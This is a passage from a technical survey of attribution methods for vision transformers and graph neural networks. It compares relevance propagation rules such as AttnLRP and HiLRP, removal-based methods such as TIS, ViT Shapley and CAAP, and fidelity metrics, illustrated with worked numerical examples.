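| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 1.94 | 17.18 |
| MaxViT-S | Local blocks and a global grid | 0.289 | 1.740 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.204 | 0.206 |
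| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.182 | 0.174 |

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the pattern to global attention. Every token affects the class score through the same softmax, so they expect the second term of the denominator to collect many contributions of varying sign, which can cancel the first term. They expect only a few contributions under windowed attention. This argument is incomplete because the sum in the formula covers the whole feature map under either kind of attention. They also didn't measure the denominator. The table shows that Grad-CAM++ is unstable on some architectures, but the reason is still a hypothesis.

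A few images account for much of Grad-CAM++'s 17.18. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.03, and the worst image scored 523. The median for plain Grad-CAM was 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ was still about eight times less stable on a typical image. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. Plain Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 in the repeat, compared with 1.94 in the main test. They attribute this difference to the software and the choice of layer. The size of the gap between the two methods therefore depends on the implementation, although Grad-CAM++ was much less stable in both tests.

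### Gradient-weighted attention

Attention rollout ignores the class score and the value vectors. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a method, often called TransMM, that uses gradients to account for both. An earlier method of theirs combined rollout with gradients and a form of relevance propagation. They dropped relevance propagation after finding that gradients alone gave more faithful results in some attention layers.

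For a vision transformer, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model on the image and store every head's attention matrix $A^{(\ell,h)}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ is the head.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to each of those matrices.
3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero, and average over the $n$ heads:

$$G^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h} \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\Big)$$

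4. Start with the identity matrix, $R^{(0)} = I$, and go through the layers from first to last, computing $R^{(\ell)} = (I + G^{(\ell)})\, R^{(\ell-1)}$.
5. Take the class token's row of the final matrix, arrange its patch scores in a grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In the three-patch example, the gradient for each attention weight is the corresponding value's effect on the class score. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.07, 0.40 and 0.05, the patches' actual contributions. With a single layer, TransMM therefore fixes the main flaw of raw attention.

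However, step 3 discards evidence against the class. If patch B's value had an effect of −2.0, B would get a score of zero, as if it were irrelevant. Discarding negative results before averaging across heads can also give a positive score to a patch with no net effect. If a patch contributes 0.4 through one head and −0.4 through another, the two cancel out, but TransMM gives the patch a score of 0.2.

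Step 4 also causes a problem in deeper models. Suppose a class score of 0.4 comes entirely from patch p. In the first layer, p's content passes to the token of patch q, and in the second layer it passes from there to the class token. Patch q's own content has no effect. In both layers, the attention weight times its gradient is 0.4, because each gradient already includes the effect of the other layer. TransMM then gives p a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while q gets 0.4 because the identity matrix represents q's token as if it still contained only q. If the class score were 4, p would get 16 and q would get 4, so even the ranking can depend on the scale of the score.

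Achtibat and colleagues make a related criticism of the earlier method, describing its results as roughly an average of squared relevance. Neither version satisfies conservation or can assign credit to the neurons in the MLPs.

### Where relevance propagation loses the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for where relevance propagation fails to keep total relevance constant. They started from input×gradient, which can be written as a propagation rule in which each operation receives relevance from above and passes it to its inputs. This let them check the total at each operation.

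Layer normalisation causes the most severe loss. It divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, so multiplying them all by 2 leaves the output practically unchanged. Since scaling the input has no effect, input×gradient assigns scores that add up to almost zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the share of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

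where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common choice $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth survives.

If a token has entries 2, 0 and −2, and the class score is its first entry after normalisation (about 1.22), input×gradient assigns the entries relevances of 0.20, 0 and −0.20, which sum to zero. A residual connection carries some relevance around the normalisation, so the final heatmap can still be non-empty, but it will misrepresent how much each block contributed.

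Multiplying attention weights by values has the opposite effect. If the output is $w v$, input×gradient assigns the full product to both the weight and the value, so the total is twice the output. The softmax complicates this because the weights also depend on the tokens. For a complete attention head with centred inputs, Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on the covariance between the tokens and the scores that determine how much attention they get. The model computes those scores from the tokens, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero.

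They tested whether these errors matter on two trained models. One was a graph transformer that recognised handwritten digits from small image regions, each represented by a node. The sum of its input×gradient scores was almost anticorrelated with the output, tending to fall as the output rose, so the scores could not be read as shares of the prediction.

### Holding attention and scale constant

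Ali and colleagues treat two quantities as constants while computing the explanation, one of which is the standard deviation in layer normalisation. With it held constant, the entries in the example above get credit of 0.82, 0 and 0.41, which add up to the output of 1.22, apart from rounding.

The second is the set of attention weights. With those fixed, attention is just a weighted sum of values, and the ordinary propagation rule applies to each entry of the vectors:

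$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij} v_j}{\sum_{j'} w_{ij'} v_{j'}}\, R(o_i)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in token $i$'s output $o_i$, and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value. All relevance goes to the values. Implementing this requires a stop-gradient command in two places, followed by ordinary input×gradient. The explanation takes no longer to compute than before.

On the two models, the sum of the scores was now much closer to the output. Small errors remained, which Ali and colleagues think come from bias terms in the linear layers.

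They also tested the two repairs separately. They added words or graph nodes to an empty input in order of relevance and recorded the probability of the correct class, where higher is better.

| Explanation | Film reviews (SST-2) | Molecules (BACE) |
|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 0.847 | 0.646 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.645 |
| Constant standard deviation only | 0.907 | 0.702 |
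| Both | 0.908 | 0.707 |

The normalisation fix accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The experiments covered text and graph transformers but no vision transformers of the kind Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced.

Treating attention as constant also prevents the explanation from crediting a patch for directing attention. Suppose a patch showing a leash causes the class token to attend more to patches showing a dog in the next layer. This influences the prediction, but the rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so the leash gets credit only for the content it passes on through values.

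The MLPs' activation functions also need a relevance rule. The usual rule passes relevance through unchanged, since each output has only one input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out these functions and used relevance rules only inside the attention blocks.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP tries to explain where the model attends as well as what it takes from there. Its rule for multiplying weights by values gives half the relevance to each:

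$$R(w_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{w_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\, o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip})$$

The index $p$ runs over the entries of the value vector, and a matching formula applies to the values. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split using Shapley values with a zero baseline, as with GOAt. In the earlier example, their rule splits patch B's contribution of 0.40 into 0.20 for its attention weight and 0.20 for its value, whereas Ali and colleagues' rule gives the value the full 0.40.

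The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax to the logits, the raw attention scores before normalisation. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current logits, which gives

$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is a logit and $s_i$ is the weight that the softmax computes from it. This is the same result as input×gradient for this one step.

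The softmax turns logits of 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first logit gets 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24. The second gets 0 because that logit is 0.

The other 0.76 goes to a bias term, the constant part of the linear approximation. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because a softmax has positive outputs even when every logit is zero. With two zero logits, for example, each weight is 0.5. Counting the bias as an extra input preserves the total, but the bias corresponds to no patch, so its share doesn't appear in the heatmap.

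Spreading the 0.76 equally over the logits would restore the total, but it would give each logit an extra 0.38 of relevance, including the second logit, whose value is 0. The next step divides by the logit plus a small constant, usually $10^{-6}$, so it would multiply that 0.38 by a million. When Achtibat and colleagues spread the bias equally in a language model, relevance scores grew to around $10^{15}$. With AttnLRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

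The share of relevance that goes to the bias grows as attention becomes more concentrated. With logits of 10 and 0, the first logit receives a relevance of less than 0.001. The value still receives its half of the relevance, but almost all of the attention weight's half goes to the bias.

The softmax rule also assigns different relevance when the same constant is added to every logit, even though the attention weights stay the same. Adding 1 to both logits gives 3 and 1, which get 0.36 and −0.12 instead of 0.24 and 0. The bias in a transformer's key layer can cause such a shift because it adds the same amount to all of a token's logits. Two models that differ only in their key biases could therefore make identical predictions for every image and still get different AttnLRP maps.

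From the logits, the relevance passes to the queries and keys, again half to each. The result of equal splitting also depends on how the model is written. Splitting a product of three factors all at once gives each a third, but splitting $(QK)V$ in two steps gives half to $V$ and a quarter each to $Q$ and $K$, while $Q(KV)$ gives half to $Q$. Linear attention can compute the same output in either order.

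The main choices for the three troublesome operations are:

| Operation | Input×gradient | Constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | Full amount to both, so the total doubles | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Linear approximation | No relevance enters | Linear approximation, with the rest going to a bias |
| Layer normalisation | Total falls almost to zero | Standard deviation held constant | Relevance passes through the division unchanged |

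For vision transformers, the rule used for the linear and convolutional layers matters more than the treatment of the softmax. Gradients become noisy in deep image models, so Achtibat and colleagues apply the $\gamma$ rule, described earlier for graph networks, to the linear layers of the MLPs and to the convolution that turns patches into tokens. This rule gives positive contributions more influence.

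To measure the effect, Achtibat and colleagues removed image regions from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and compared how quickly the model's score fell. A larger gap between the two orders is better. On ViT-B/16, treating attention as constant gave a gap of 2.53 without the $\gamma$ rule and 6.06 with it. AttnLRP with the $\gamma$ rule gave 6.19. Passing relevance through the softmax therefore added little, and they suggest skipping that step in vision transformers when speed is a priority. They also say that users need to tune $\gamma$ for each model and dataset.

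In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues compared the two attention rules by how much relevance each preserved. Treating attention as constant preserved 0.82 of the total, while AttnLRP's softmax rule preserved only 0.29. On ViT-B, the softmax rule's maps located the object better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. Users who want a map that adds up to the prediction have reason to treat attention as constant, even if the map looks less precise.

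Conservation doesn't guarantee that removing a part will change the output by that part's relevance. AttnLRP gives patch B's weight and value 0.20 each, but setting either to zero while holding everything else constant would remove the full 0.40. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such disagreements between relevance scores and the effects of removing one input at a time.

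### Credit for position

Each token starts as the sum of a patch's vector and a position embedding, so the relevance that reaches it belongs partly to the patch's content and partly to its place in the image. If an entry of the token has a relevance of 1, and 0.6 of its value comes from the patch and 0.2 from the position, the ordinary rule gives 0.75 of the relevance to the patch and 0.25 to the position.

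A pixel heatmap can't show the 0.25 assigned to position separately. Leaving it out breaks conservation, while adding it to the patch suggests that the model responded to what the patch shows. Ali and colleagues didn't face this problem in their conservation check because they summed the tokens' relevance after position had been mixed in.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers have been missing this positional relevance, and gives rules for tracing it. Reporting this relevance separately could show, for example, that a model trained on centred objects favours the middle of the picture regardless of what appears there.

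LibraGrad, a method from 2024, also addresses the imbalances that transformers create in gradients. It removes some backward paths and rescales others without changing the model's predictions. For example, treating attention as constant removes a path, while giving each factor half of a product's credit rescales the paths through them. Because LibraGrad corrects the gradient itself, other gradient-based methods can use the result.

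### Transformers that reduce resolution

The rules so far cover models that keep the same grid of tokens throughout. Hierarchical transformers such as Swin shrink the grid between stages, which requires further rules. HiLRP supplies them by sorting the operations in these models into four types:

- **Linear maps**, such as the layers that compute queries and values, use the $\gamma$ rule.
- **Products of two quantities that both depend on the image**, such as attention weights times values, send all the relevance to one factor and hold the other constant.
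- **Normalisation and gating** hold the divisor or gate constant.
- **Rearrangements**, such as dividing the tokens into windows or shifting those windows, move each token's relevance along with it.

If every operation preserves the total credit, so does any sequence of them. To explain a new model built from these operations, a user only needs to label each part with its type.

Swin reduces resolution by patch merging. It joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens into one long vector, normalises it, and applies a learned linear map. Joining vectors is a rearrangement, so the only new question is how to pass relevance through the linear map:

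$$R(a_p) = \sum_o \frac{a_p\, (W_{op})^+}{\sum_{p'} a_{p'}\, (W_{op'})^+ + \epsilon}\, R(y_o)$$

Here $a_p$ is an entry of the joined vector, $y_o$ is an entry of the merged token, and $(W_{op})^+$ is the weight between them, or zero if the weight is negative.

Suppose the four tokens have one entry each, with values 2, 1, 1 and 1 and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The merged token is then 3. If its relevance is also 3, the ordinary rule gives the four tokens 2, 1, 1 and −1. The formula above ignores the negative weight and gives them 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. HiLRP uses a milder version with $\gamma = 0.25$, which gives about 1.88, 0.94, 0.94 and −0.75. The total is 3 each time.

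The formula separates positive from negative contributions only if the activations aren't negative. Activations can't be negative in a graph network with ReLU units, but a transformer's normalised tokens usually have negative entries. If two entries are 1 and −1 and both weights are 1, the denominator is almost zero and the scores become very large. Achtibat and colleagues' version of the $\gamma$ rule avoids this by using the sign of each contribution, which is the product of the activation and the weight.

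Other models shrink the grid with a convolution whose windows can overlap. HiLRP uses the same formula for each window and, when a token falls into several windows, adds up the credit the token gets from each.

Even when the rule is correct, the software can fail to apply it to a normalisation layer, for example because a model library defines its own variant of a standard layer. The relevance passing through that layer can then add up to exactly zero without triggering an error. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if it finds one without a rule. A similar problem arises when the explained score is the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, because making the image's vector longer doesn't change the similarity. HiLRP holds the vector lengths constant for the same reason that it holds the standard deviation constant.

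In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues compared the total relevance at the pixels with the class score. A perfect result would be 1.

| Model | AttnLRP without rules for reducing resolution | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The AttnLRP maps still peaked on the object in 80 to 98 per cent of images, so a test of location wouldn't have revealed the problem. HiLRP avoids the zeros, but its totals are far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, the heatmap accounts for only 13 per cent of the class score. The paper's proof applies to the individual operations on tokens, apart from biases and the small constants in the denominators. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the total drifts when the $\gamma$ rule passes relevance through the first convolutional layers to the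 pixels.

They also state that conservation holds for every value of $\gamma$, but in their own results for EfficientViT-B2, the total grows sharply when $\gamma$ is close to zero. Changing $\gamma$ also moves the brightest part of the heatmap on every model, and no theory determines the right value.

Some models contain operations outside the four types. MobileViT normalises over the whole image, so every location depends on every other, and HiLRP has no satisfactory rule for that step. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a more general method, DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the basic operations that machine-learning software records when it runs a model. It works backward through that record, normally waiting at each operation until all the relevance from later operations has arrived. This removes the need to write rules for each new kind of layer, but not the need to decide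 how each basic operation should divide its relevance.

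## How can a patch or an edge be removed without misleading the model?

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley values only change the input and rerun the model, so they need no rules for passing credit backward. Their results depend on what replaces the missing part. Suppose we paint the snow around a skier grey to test whether a classifier uses it. The score may fall because the snow is gone, or because the model has not encountered a skier in front of a large grey shape before. These methods count both effects as the importance of the snow.

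No replacement is neutral for every picture. Black, grey and the average colour of the dataset all create new edges and shapes. Blurring creates fewer, but it leaves information behind. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each patch with a block of its own mean colour, which removes texture but keeps the colour. A patch of blue sky would stay blue, so a model that recognises sky by its colour would give the same output, and the patch would get no credit.

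### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the replacement pixels rather than by the loss of the original ones. To measure it, they removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs in three orders (random, most salient first, and least salient first). They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

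ResNet-50 classified an image of a flatworm with patches blacked out as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. With half of each image removed at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

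This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for ViT-S, which still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so some of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

The bias also affects explanations. The researchers ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no replacement colour. This agreement doesn't show that the explanations were right.

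In a second, more informative test, the researchers removed the top patches under each of four rankings: the model's own LIME explanation, that of a copy trained with another seed, that of the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions about equally fast. On ViT-S, the model's own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the copy's; the other two had little effect.

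Retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches missing largely fixed the problem. The same retraining barely changed ViT-S, so Jain and colleagues conclude that vision transformers don't need it.

### Deleting and zeroing

Dropping tokens also has a side effect, which is easiest to see in a graph. Suppose an account in a payment network has four neighbours with risk values of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and a GNN scores the account by their mean.

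| Change | Mean |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Delete the edge to a neighbour with value 0 | 4/3 |
| Set that neighbour's features to zero | 1 |
| Delete the edge to the neighbour with value 4 | 0 |
| Set that neighbour's features to zero | 0 |

Deleting a neighbour's edge and zeroing its features have the same effect on the score for the risky neighbour, but not for a harmless one. Deleting a harmless neighbour's edge raises the score by a third, because the network now divides by three instead of four. Zeroing its features changes nothing, because they were already zero. If the network summed the neighbours' values instead of averaging them, neither way of removing a harmless neighbour would change the score.

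Deleting an edge and changing the neighbour's features are both valid, but they answer different questions. If an investigator asks what would have happened without that payment, we should delete the edge, which correctly shows that a harmless contact was lowering the score. If the question is what the neighbour's features added, we should keep the edge and change the features. Zero may not be the right replacement, since a risk of zero is itself evidence of safety.

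Deleting a whole node changes more than deleting one edge or zeroing the node's features. It removes all of the node's edges at once, so every neighbour's average changes, and in a graph-level prediction the node also disappears from the readout. After a single edge is deleted, the node may still reach the target by another route. A node with zeroed features still relays messages, as in the earlier Shapley example.

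Self-attention behaves like the mean. If the class token attends equally to four patches whose values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, its output is 1, and dropping an empty patch raises it to 4/3. In general, when token $k$ goes, token $i$'s weight on each remaining token $j$ becomes

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{1 - w_{ik}}$$

Dropping a token with an attention weight of 0.01 barely changes the other weights, but dropping one with a weight of 0.5 doubles them. Setting the empty patch's value vector to zero would leave the output at 1. Painting the patch black neither drops its token nor sets its value vector to zero, because the patch still produces a token.

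Attention masking is another way to drop tokens. It sets the raw attention scores of the missing tokens to a very large negative number before each softmax, so their weights become zero. For a model that predicts from the class token, the result is the same as leaving the tokens out, but masking conveniently keeps the same number of tokens for every image in a batch. Masking after the softmax instead sets a weight to zero without rescaling the others, so the output in the example stays at 1 but the weights add up to only 0.75, a total that never occurred in training.

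### Sampling tokens

*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, presents TIS, an explanation method similar to RISE. TIS drops tokens instead of covering pixels, and it takes its masks from the model's activations instead of drawing them at random.

TIS first runs the model on the full image and records every entry of every patch token in every layer. Each entry gives a map over the 196 patches. A clustering algorithm groups these maps into 1,024 typical ones, and each typical map becomes a mask that keeps the 98 patches where it is highest. The model then runs once per mask on the 98 surviving tokens. The score of patch $i$ is

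$$\mathrm{TIS}_i = \frac{\sum_m M_{im}\, p_m}{\sum_m M_{im}}$$

where $M_{im}$ is 1 if mask $m$ keeps the patch and 0 otherwise, and $p_m$ is the probability of the class under that mask. This is the average probability over all the masks that keep the patch. If three masks keep it and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it scores 0.6. Two patches that always appear in the same masks get the same score, even if the model uses only one of them.

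The method needs no retraining, and Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks. It doesn't work directly on hierarchical models such as Swin, which merge tokens in fixed groups and so need a complete grid.

They tested TIS on 5,000 ImageNet images with the deletion score and the insertion score, which is the average probability as pixels are added from most to least important (higher is better). On ViT-Base, with missing pixels set to the mean colour, the gap between insertion and deletion was 0.42 for TIS, 0.30 for RISE and 0.11 for integrated gradients. When the missing pixels were blurred instead, integrated gradients came first with 0.38, and TIS had 0.28. The explanations were the same in both tests, so the ranking depended on how the missing pixels were filled in.

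Using probabilities also causes a problem for TIS. In one example, the model classified a photograph labelled "kite" as a bald eagle with 99.8 per cent confidence, and the map for "kite" highlighted the background. Hiding the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle", and since the probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "kite" can rise without any evidence for a kite.

### Training a model to accept missing patches

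Every TIS mask removes half the tokens, so it matters whether a standard vision transformer can handle that many missing tokens. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches in several ways and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed from those for the full image. They tried masking attention before the softmax, masking it after the softmax, zeroing pixels, zeroing tokens, and substituting patches from other images.

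Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, all the models that hadn't been fine-tuned diverged from their full-image predictions, even with attention masking. Fine-tuning on images with patches removed at random largely solved this, and it mattered more than the removal method, since zeroing pixels then worked about as well as attention masking.

This result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining, and with the claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. Jain and colleagues mainly counted changes in the top class, which can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Covert and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. The two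 teams also used different models and datasets, and nobody has isolated the cause.

For Shapley values, it is safer to assume that fine-tuning is necessary. The formula gives every subset size equal weight, so about three quarters of the calculation uses images with more than a quarter of their patches missing.

The method, ViT Shapley, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from partial images. With perfect training, the surrogate $g$ would output the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches $x_S$:

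$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_S\big]$$

This is a sensible definition of "absent", but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and in the data the two are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At the input $(1, 1)$, the surrogate outputs 0.5 when given neither feature and 1 when given either or both, because each feature reveals the other. Both features then get a Shapley value of 0.25, although $x_2$ has no effect on the model's output. With a zero baseline and the original model, $x_1$ would get 1 and $x_2$ would get 0, but this requires running the model on $(1, 0)$, which never occurs in the data. In a photograph, a patch of a dog's ear could similarly get credit because it reveals that a snout is nearby.

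Calculating Shapley values for 196 patches by sampling is slow, so Covert and colleagues train a second transformer, the explainer, to predict them. Training needs no correct answers to copy. For random sets of patches $S$, it minimises

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2$$

where $v(S)$ is the surrogate's output when it sees only $S$. With the right mix of set sizes, the exact Shapley values minimise this loss, provided that they add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The explainer enforces that total by spreading any shortfall equally over the patches. Covert and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. The minimum is unknown in practice, however, so a user can't turn the proof into an error estimate for a particular model.

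Training the explainer on a machine with two graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 60 hours for MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. The trained explainer then produces the scores for every class in one pass. KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed roughly 120,000 runs of the model to match the explainer's accuracy.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
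|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley had an advantage here, because the test used the same surrogate that was used to train its explainer. It also led when the researchers measured accuracy with a separately trained model. When they retrained a classifier on the masked images, though, several other methods did better at deletion. Covert and colleagues think the classifier could infer the class from which tokens were dropped, since removing exactly the patches that show a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. Without position embeddings, which let the model locate the hole, ViT Shapley led again when few patches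 were missing.

The amount of training it requires has limited the method's use. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, left it out of their ImageNet tests because the explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes. They also cite its faithfulness score of only 0.294 on ImageNette, which equals the gap between insertion and deletion in the table. The low score is a poor reason to exclude the method, because the surrogate handles missing patches so well that its score is still 0.951 under random deletion, so no method could produce a very large gap.

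### Patching internal activations

Another approach copies a patch's internal activations into the model's run on a blank image, without changing any pixels. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) presents one version, CAAP. It runs the model on the photograph and on an all-white image and stores both sets of activations. For each patch, it then replaces the white image's activations for the 3 by 3 block centred on that patch with those from the photograph. It does this in the first two thirds of the layers, or 16 of 24 in a large model. The patch's score is the resulting class score, read from the class token.

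Giving each patch its own class token lets the software compute all the scores in one pass, after one ordinary pass on the photograph. Using white, black or noise for the blank image made little difference. The 3 by 3 block mattered because single patches often carried too little information to produce a clear score, but it also means that neighbouring scores share most of their evidence.

CAAP had a larger gap between insertion and deletion scores than ten other methods in five of seven comparisons. A LibraGrad method did better on the DeiT3 model (35.8 points versus 33.3), as did RISE on a set of difficult images (23.1 versus 20.3).

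CAAP's scores don't measure what a patch's pixels contribute, because the patch's activations already contain information from elsewhere in the image. In a transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) took the middle-layer activation of one object from an image with two objects and put it in the same place in an image with one. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The object counts as one in either image, so its activation must have contained information about the other object or about the total. Similarly, a patch of grass beside a dog could score highly in CAAP because its activations contain information about the dog. Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the model's depth to limit this effect, since attention within an object peaks in the middle layers and tokens take in more of the background later.

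CAAP also causes distribution shift. The white tokens keep their stored activations regardless of the patch beside them, which puts the model in a state that no real image would produce. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that these activations are unusual, but they found no loss of performance in practice.

### Keeping altered graphs close to the training data

GNNs have no equivalent of a blank image, and a fragment of a molecule may resemble nothing in the training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tests for this problem on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, by removing the least informative edges first. Accuracy should then stay the same, so a drop means that the altered graphs themselves are misleading the model. It tests both "hard" removal, which deletes the edge, and "soft" removal, which keeps the edge but gives it a weight of zero. Fine-tuning the GNN at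 each level of removal reduced the loss of accuracy.

According to *RAW-Explainer* (2025), other researchers instead train a separate evaluator, a GNN that learns from graphs with randomly dropped edges. This is the graph version of Covert and colleagues' surrogate, and it shares the drawback that the explanation partly describes a different model. *RAW-Explainer* also points out a limit of this training for knowledge graphs, whose edges are facts such as "Paris is in France". An explanation of a prediction on a knowledge graph is usually a small cluster of facts about a few entities, and dropping edges evenly across the whole graph may not prepare the evaluator for such clusters.

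In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the original model and change how explanations are tested. The usual test gives the model only the explanation subgraph. Their score, OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR, where OOD means out-of-distribution), instead keeps the subgraph fixed and alters the rest of the graph. If the subgraph determines the prediction, the prediction should stay the same.

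Ideally, OAR would find the smallest change outside the subgraph that alters the prediction. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) explains that this search is too hard, so OAR makes random changes and averages the results. It gives more weight to altered graphs that resemble the training data. Fang and colleagues measure this resemblance by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds graphs, and weight each altered graph by the reciprocal of its rebuilding error.

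Suppose three altered graphs give the predicted class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the third has ten times the rebuilding error of the others. The plain average is 0.6, but with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 it rises to 0.81. The third graph may have changed the prediction only because it was unlike the graphs the model was trained on. For large datasets, Fang and colleagues offer a faster version, SimOAR, which skips the autoencoder and assumes that graphs with more changes are less like the training graphs. They report that it is only slightly less accurate.

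The weights are only as reliable as the autoencoder, which may rebuild a molecule with one impossible bond almost perfectly and a rare but real molecule badly. Reweighting also can't create realistic graphs, so if random changes never produce a plausible molecule, OAR has no reliable predictions to weight more heavily.

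## Do faithfulness scores tell good explanations from bad ones?

Researchers also use removal to grade explanations. They delete the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highly, rerun the model and record how much the output changes. Deletion can create inputs unlike the training data, so distribution shift can distort the score as well as the explanation. A useful score has to be low for random attributions and high for a correct description of the model, even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

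### Fidelity scores for graphs

The usual scores for graph explanations are Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with explanation subgraphs $S_i$, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big]$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the graph without the explanation. Some papers use accuracy instead of probability. According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a high Fidelity+ means that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fidelity− means that it is sufficient. The terms vary, though. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, give "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+, so readers need to check the formula behind the label.

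The survey also describes a characterisation score that combines the two:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)}$$

Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". An explanation that contains one group has a Fidelity− of 0, which is ideal, but its Fidelity+ is also 0 because the other group remains, so the combined score is 0. If removing both groups lowers the probability by 0.8, an explanation that contains both scores 0.89. The whole molecule also scores 0.89 if removing everything has the same effect. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of graph explanations, also notes that the full input is always a faithful explanation. Fidelity therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the explanation's size.

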